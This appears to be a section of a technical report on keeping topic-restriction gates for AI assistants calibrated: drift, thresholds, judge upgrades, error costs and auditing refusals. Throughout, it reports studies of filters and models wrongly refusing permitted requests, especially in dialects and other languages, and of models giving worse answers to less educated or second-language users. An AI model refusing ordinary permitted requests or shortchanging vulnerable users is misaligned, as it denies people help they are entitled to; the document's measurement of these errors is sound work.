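A gate that refused 1% of permitted messages in testing may refuse far more a few months later. Zhou distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right response to an input changes. For a topic gate, data drift is often a change of style, such as more customers writing in dialect, and concept drift is a change of scope, such as a new product.

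Changing the threshold is enough only if permitted requests still get lower off-topic scores than off-topic requests. If typing errors raise every score by 0.1, raising the threshold by 0.1 restores the gate's earlier decisions. But if questions about a new roaming package score higher than requests for recipes, no threshold can accept the questions and refuse the recipes, so the gate needs examples of those questions or a revised rule.

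| Change | Kind | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, dialect, second-language wording | Style | New threshold if the ranking holds, otherwise examples in that style |
| Pasted documents | Style | Examples with documents attached |
| Seasonal questions | Scope, if the examples omit them | Examples from the previous year |
| New product | Scope | New examples or an edited rule |
| New embedding model | Neither | New threshold, with the examples embedded again |
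| New judge | Neither | Depends on whether the ranking changed |

Adding examples usually requires a new threshold. In a nearest-neighbour gate, a new example can shorten the distance from a request to its nearest example but never lengthen it, so the gate becomes more lenient at the same threshold.

The work needed to update a gate depends on its type. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) compares classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity with simpler ones that store only its average for each class. When the classes change, the trained classifiers need retraining, but the simpler ones, like gates that measure distance, do not. The trained classifiers were usually better at fine distinctions, while the simpler ones held up better when a prompt mixed intents or contained misleading wording.

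### Typing errors, languages and dialects

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on thresholds. Brom tested models that choose from a list of options, such as the possible intents of a voice command, and report their confidence. A gate accepts the decision if the confidence is high enough and otherwise passes it to a person, with the aim that at least 95% of accepted decisions are right. These gates depend on a threshold in the same way as a topic allowlist, though they don't reject off-topic requests.

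Ordinary typing errors were enough to break that guarantee. Brom added errors to Portuguese commands, including typos in a tenth of the words and missing accents. One fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.9%, and thresholds chosen on clean text then failed in essentially every trial. Jev, a commercial model, lost only about a point of accuracy, but its thresholds still missed the target in 15% of trials in Portuguese and 75% in English.

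High confidence gave little protection against typos. When Brom searched for the most damaging single typo in each command, the fine-tuned model changed its decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands. In English, misspelling one word in "open temperature" changed its classification from a weather query to a music request. Adding errors to the training text recovered about half the accuracy lost to noise in Portuguese, without reducing accuracy on clean text.

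Thresholds also transferred poorly between languages. With a threshold set on English commands, Jev met its accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other locales, because its accuracy on the English commands it accepted was just 1.2 points above the target. Setting a separate threshold for each locale increased the number of locales where a weaker model, Laya, met the target from one to 35. But Laya then decided a median of only 45 commands per 1,000 by itself and handed off the rest.

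Evidence on dialects is mixed. In *Improving Dialectal Slot and Intent Detection with Auxiliary Tasks* (2025), an early multilingual model chose the right intent for 99% of requests in English, 75% in German and 66% in a South Tyrolean dialect. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) describes such gaps between standard language and dialect as a common finding. These studies measure how often models confuse one intent with another, not how often they refuse requests.

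*Not Safe for All* (2026) comes closer to measuring wrongful refusals, though it studies a filter on image prompts. The filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English, so dialect alone doesn't explain the increase. Another filter instead missed more harmful prompts when they were in dialect.

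If a gate refuses too many permitted requests from one group and also misses that group's off-topic ones, moving the threshold makes one of the two errors worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) makes this argument about harmful-content filters. It tested five systems in eleven languages and found only one system with both errors in the same language, so the combination may be uncommon.

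Refusals by the assistant's own model may be a smaller problem with recent models. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, compared with 0.44% overall. If each language had 400 questions, those two rates amount to only 14 refusals in total. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Lei and colleagues found much larger differences between languages when models had to enforce a narrow scope, so low refusal rates on general medical questions are weak evidence of how often a restricted assistant would refuse.

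*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models gave second-language users worse answers and that Claude withheld more from less educated users, but those models are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model had the same refusal rate, 11%, for standard and African American English. This is weak evidence of equal treatment because the prompts presented both dialects together, so a refusal would presumably count against both.

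A high AUROC can hide these problems too. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text that had a high AUROC on unfamiliar subjects but rated 60% of the human-written texts at least 95% likely to be machine-written.

### Retrieved and pasted documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents before answering, and some gates read what the search finds. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, October 2025) tested how retrieved text affects five language models used as filters for harmful content. The study attached five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts with and without the passages.

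On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, ranging from 3 to 24% across the filters. About 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the filters judged the assistant's answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed, and 64% of a hand-checked sample of 150 changes were for the worse. Most of the effect came from a single passage, and even randomly chosen passages changed verdicts.

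She and her colleagues also tried 1,569 harmless queries from benchmarks of excessive refusal. The filters changed about 14% of their verdicts on these, but two thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages seem to have pushed verdicts towards "safe" whatever the query was. A topic gate might have a similar weakness, since passages from a billing manual could make almost any request look like a billing question.

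Two simple remedies did little. In the one model with usable results, more reasoning reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for queries and 1.5 for answers. Telling the filters to ignore the documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining changes on queries made the verdict worse. A deployer can avoid the problem by running the gate on the customer's message before retrieving any documents.

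That doesn't help when the customer pastes a document into the message. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an assistant's instructions. Legal vocabulary raised the rate of false alarms on legitimate queries, and format changes, such as padding a message with surrounding text, also mainly caused false alarms. Pasting in a debt collector's letter could therefore make the gate more likely to refuse a customer's message, although the Wikipedia passages made filters more lenient. The deployer has to test the gate on the documents its own customers send.

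### Replacing the embedding model or the judge

A deployer can also break a gate by upgrading its embedding model. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) applied the same similarity threshold to six embedding models. At a cosine of 0.8, one model accepted 17.5% of sentence pairs and another accepted 84.5%, while people rated 24.5% of the pairs that similar. A gate that accepts requests above 0.8 could therefore go from strict to very lenient when the deployer switches models.

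The six models ranked the pairs almost equally well, so resetting the threshold repairs most of the damage. Some remains because any two models ranked two pairs in opposite orders in 8 to 15% of comparisons. The new model also needs its own embeddings of the permitted examples. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) translates new embeddings into the old model's space, which recovers 95 to 99% of search accuracy. That is useful for a database of millions of texts, but a gate with 2,000 examples can embed them again.

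Replacing a language model that acts as judge is riskier. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. They separate three kinds of change:

- The scores all move up or down while the order stays the same, which a new threshold can fix.
- The order changes, so the user has to score everything again with the new judge.
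- The judge stops making distinctions, in which case the user should not deploy it.

The newer Qwen model mostly showed the first kind and became more lenient. The newer Mistral model showed the third, giving 93% of proposals the same score while still writing a specific justification for each. A deployer who read only the justifications would have missed the change. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new model with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before switching to it. For a topic gate, that set should include near requests, since a new judge that still refuses recipes may handle questions about late fees differently than the old one did.

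*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure for any update, the share of requests on which the old and new versions disagree:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

It recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh set of shifted requests. A high D identifies the requests that someone should read. It isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting mistakes.

### When new topics arrive

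Brom also simulated changes during use, in streams of 9,000 commands. In one, commands from five kinds of situation absent from the training data started arriving partway through. In another, two pairs of intents swapped labels, which resembles a company changing its scope. For the 500-command windows after the change, the table gives the share in which fewer than 95% of accepted decisions were right.

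| Response | New situations | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Retraining every 3,000 commands | 83% | 62% |
| New threshold for every window | 37% | 21% |

The new thresholds worked best, partly because they sent more commands to people, who had to label 302 per 1,000 in one stream and 572 per 1,000 in the other. The result therefore contradicts the advice to collect new examples less than it seems to. A topic gate without human reviewers would have to refuse those messages or pass them to another model. The threshold result is also exploratory, because Brom had planned to test a different method, which failed to beat regular retraining.

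Routine retraining can also do harm. When the stream changed from Portuguese to English, the gate fell below the target in 3% of windows without retraining and in 26% with regular retraining. But *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found that a classifier of Stack Exchange questions got steadily worse without retraining and recovered after each quarterly update. A deployer should therefore check that its gate has deteriorated before retraining it.

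### Setting a threshold from permitted traffic

The method for setting a nearest-neighbour gate's threshold used only permitted requests. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a more general method that comes with a guarantee. The company keeps n permitted requests out of the gate's training and compares each new request with them. For off-topic scores s, the measure is

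u(x) = (1 + number of held-out requests with a score of at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The gate refuses x if u(x) is at most t. Suppose the company holds out 999 requests and 19 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then u is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so the gate refuses the request if t is 0.05 and accepts it if t is 0.01.

The chance of refusing a permitted request is then at most t. If the new request comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to have any rank when all 1,000 are sorted by score, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50. This holds for any scoring method, even one that can't recognise off-topic requests. The smallest possible u is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1% needs at least 99 held-out requests.

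The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of requests a company might have held out. Bates and colleagues warn that companies with "unlucky" sets can have persistently higher error rates. With 99 held-out requests and t at 0.05, about one company in eleven would refuse more than 8% of permitted requests. With 1,999 held-out requests, the rate would typically be within half a percentage point of 5%. Bates and colleagues also give an adjusted version whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of companies, such as 90%, but it catches fewer off-topic requests.

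The held-out requests must also all be permitted ones, so someone has to remove any off-topic messages first. If a company uses 1,000 raw messages and the 20 off-topic ones have the highest scores, a threshold meant to refuse the top 1% will let half of those 20 through.

The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the held-out requests and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Drift in the traffic breaks this assumption. Suppose a company sets its threshold for 5% wrongful refusals and then launches a roaming package. If questions about the package become a tenth of permitted traffic and the gate refuses 60% of them, the overall rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions that allow for some shifts in the inputs by giving more weight to held-out requests that resemble current traffic. This helps when the mix of requests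 changes, but not when a new product prompts questions unlike any in the held-out set.

Even small shifts can matter. Brom used a related method whose guarantees should fail in at most 5% of trials. When Brom checked one model on new items from the same dataset, a guarantee of 99% accuracy failed in 30% of trials.

### What each error costs

The choice of t depends on the cost of each error. Let A be the cost of answering an off-topic request, B the cost of refusing a permitted one, and p the probability that a request is off-topic. Refusing is cheaper on average when pA > (1 − p)B, so the gate should refuse when

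p > B / (A + B).

If a restaurant loses 5 cents by answering a recipe request and $5 by turning away a customer, it should refuse only when p, the probability that the request is off-topic, exceeds 0.99. If a pharmacy loses $50 by answering an off-topic request and $5 by turning away a customer, it should refuse when p exceeds 0.09. Brom derives a similar rule for passing uncertain cases to a person.

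The formula works only if p is accurate for live traffic, and a classifier trained on balanced data will overstate p. To correct the estimate, the deployer converts it to odds and multiplies by the odds of an off-topic message in live traffic. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. With 2% of traffic off-topic, the corrected odds are 19 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. A score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 2%.

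This affects the Singapore government's gate, which Chua and colleagues trained on balanced data and typically use with a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. If off-topic messages are rare in an assistant's traffic, such a threshold implies that answering one is far worse than refusing a legitimate user. The practical effect could be small, because few requests may score in that range.

The relative harm of the two errors also determines whether a gate is worth having at all. In the opening example, the gate that refuses 15% of permitted messages prevents 1,900 off-topic answers but causes 14,700 wrongful refusals. It beats having no gate only if an off-topic answer is more than 7.7 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. The gate that refuses 1% beats having no gate if an off-topic answer is more than about half as harmful as a wrongful refusal.

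### Two thresholds and a slower check

A deployer can reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances by using two thresholds. The gate accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, refuses those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower check, such as a large language model given the written scope.

Suppose the first gate in the example, instead of refusing 16,600 messages, sends them to a second check that catches 95% of off-topic messages and wrongly refuses 5% of permitted ones. The second check refuses 1,805 off-topic messages and 735 permitted ones, so 71% of refusals are right, up from 11%. Five in six customers never wait for the second check. These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is optimistic if both misread the same unusual wording.

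Widening the middle band brings diminishing returns. When Brom sent the least certain 10% of Jev's Portuguese decisions to people, they caught 32 of the 53 errors, or about one error for every three reviews. The next 10% yielded about one error for every six reviews, and after that almost no errors were left to catch. Four errors remained among the 728 decisions to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00. Confident mistakes like these never reach the second check, so this arrangement offers little protection against a disguise that completely fools the first gate.

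### Monitoring a gate when refused customers leave

Complaints are a poor measure of wrongful refusals, because customers the assistant turns away may close the chat or telephone instead. If 1% of the 14,700 wrongly refused messages led to a complaint, the company would receive 147 complaints in 100,000 messages and might conclude that the gate worked well. Chat logs also show when people rephrase a refused message, but they may be either wrongly refused customers or people trying to disguise a request.

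Reading the refused messages is more informative. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examined unique utterances that a voice assistant had failed to handle. About 71% were accidental activations, such as background speech, and 24% were clear requests for things the assistant could do. So roughly four in five of the utterances meant for the assistant were requests it should have served. The study counted each utterance once, so it doesn't show how often these failures occurred.

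Random samples of refusals quickly expose a bad gate. In the example, a random sample of 200 refused messages would include about 177 permitted ones. Wrongful acceptances are much harder to find this way, because only 100 of the 83,400 accepted messages are off-topic, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Reviewers can look more often at accepted messages with scores near the threshold, but they also need some random ones to find mistakes with scores far from it. Brom's audits covered 5% of accepted decisions, or about 25 per window. The method that relied on them typically took about 1,900 commands to start retraining after new situations appeared.

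A refusal rate can rise because users send more off-topic requests, legitimate customers word their requests in new ways, or the gate changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) isolates the last cause by having the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items with human labels. The items never change, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. If those scores are stable while refusals rise, the traffic has changed, and someone has to read the new refusals to find out how.

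The company should also avoid resetting its threshold using only the messages that the gate accepted. Those messages exclude the permitted requests it refused, so cutting off the top 5% of scores again makes the gate stricter each time. After four rounds, it would refuse about 19% of permitted requests (1 − 0.95⁴), although each update appeared to refuse only 5%.
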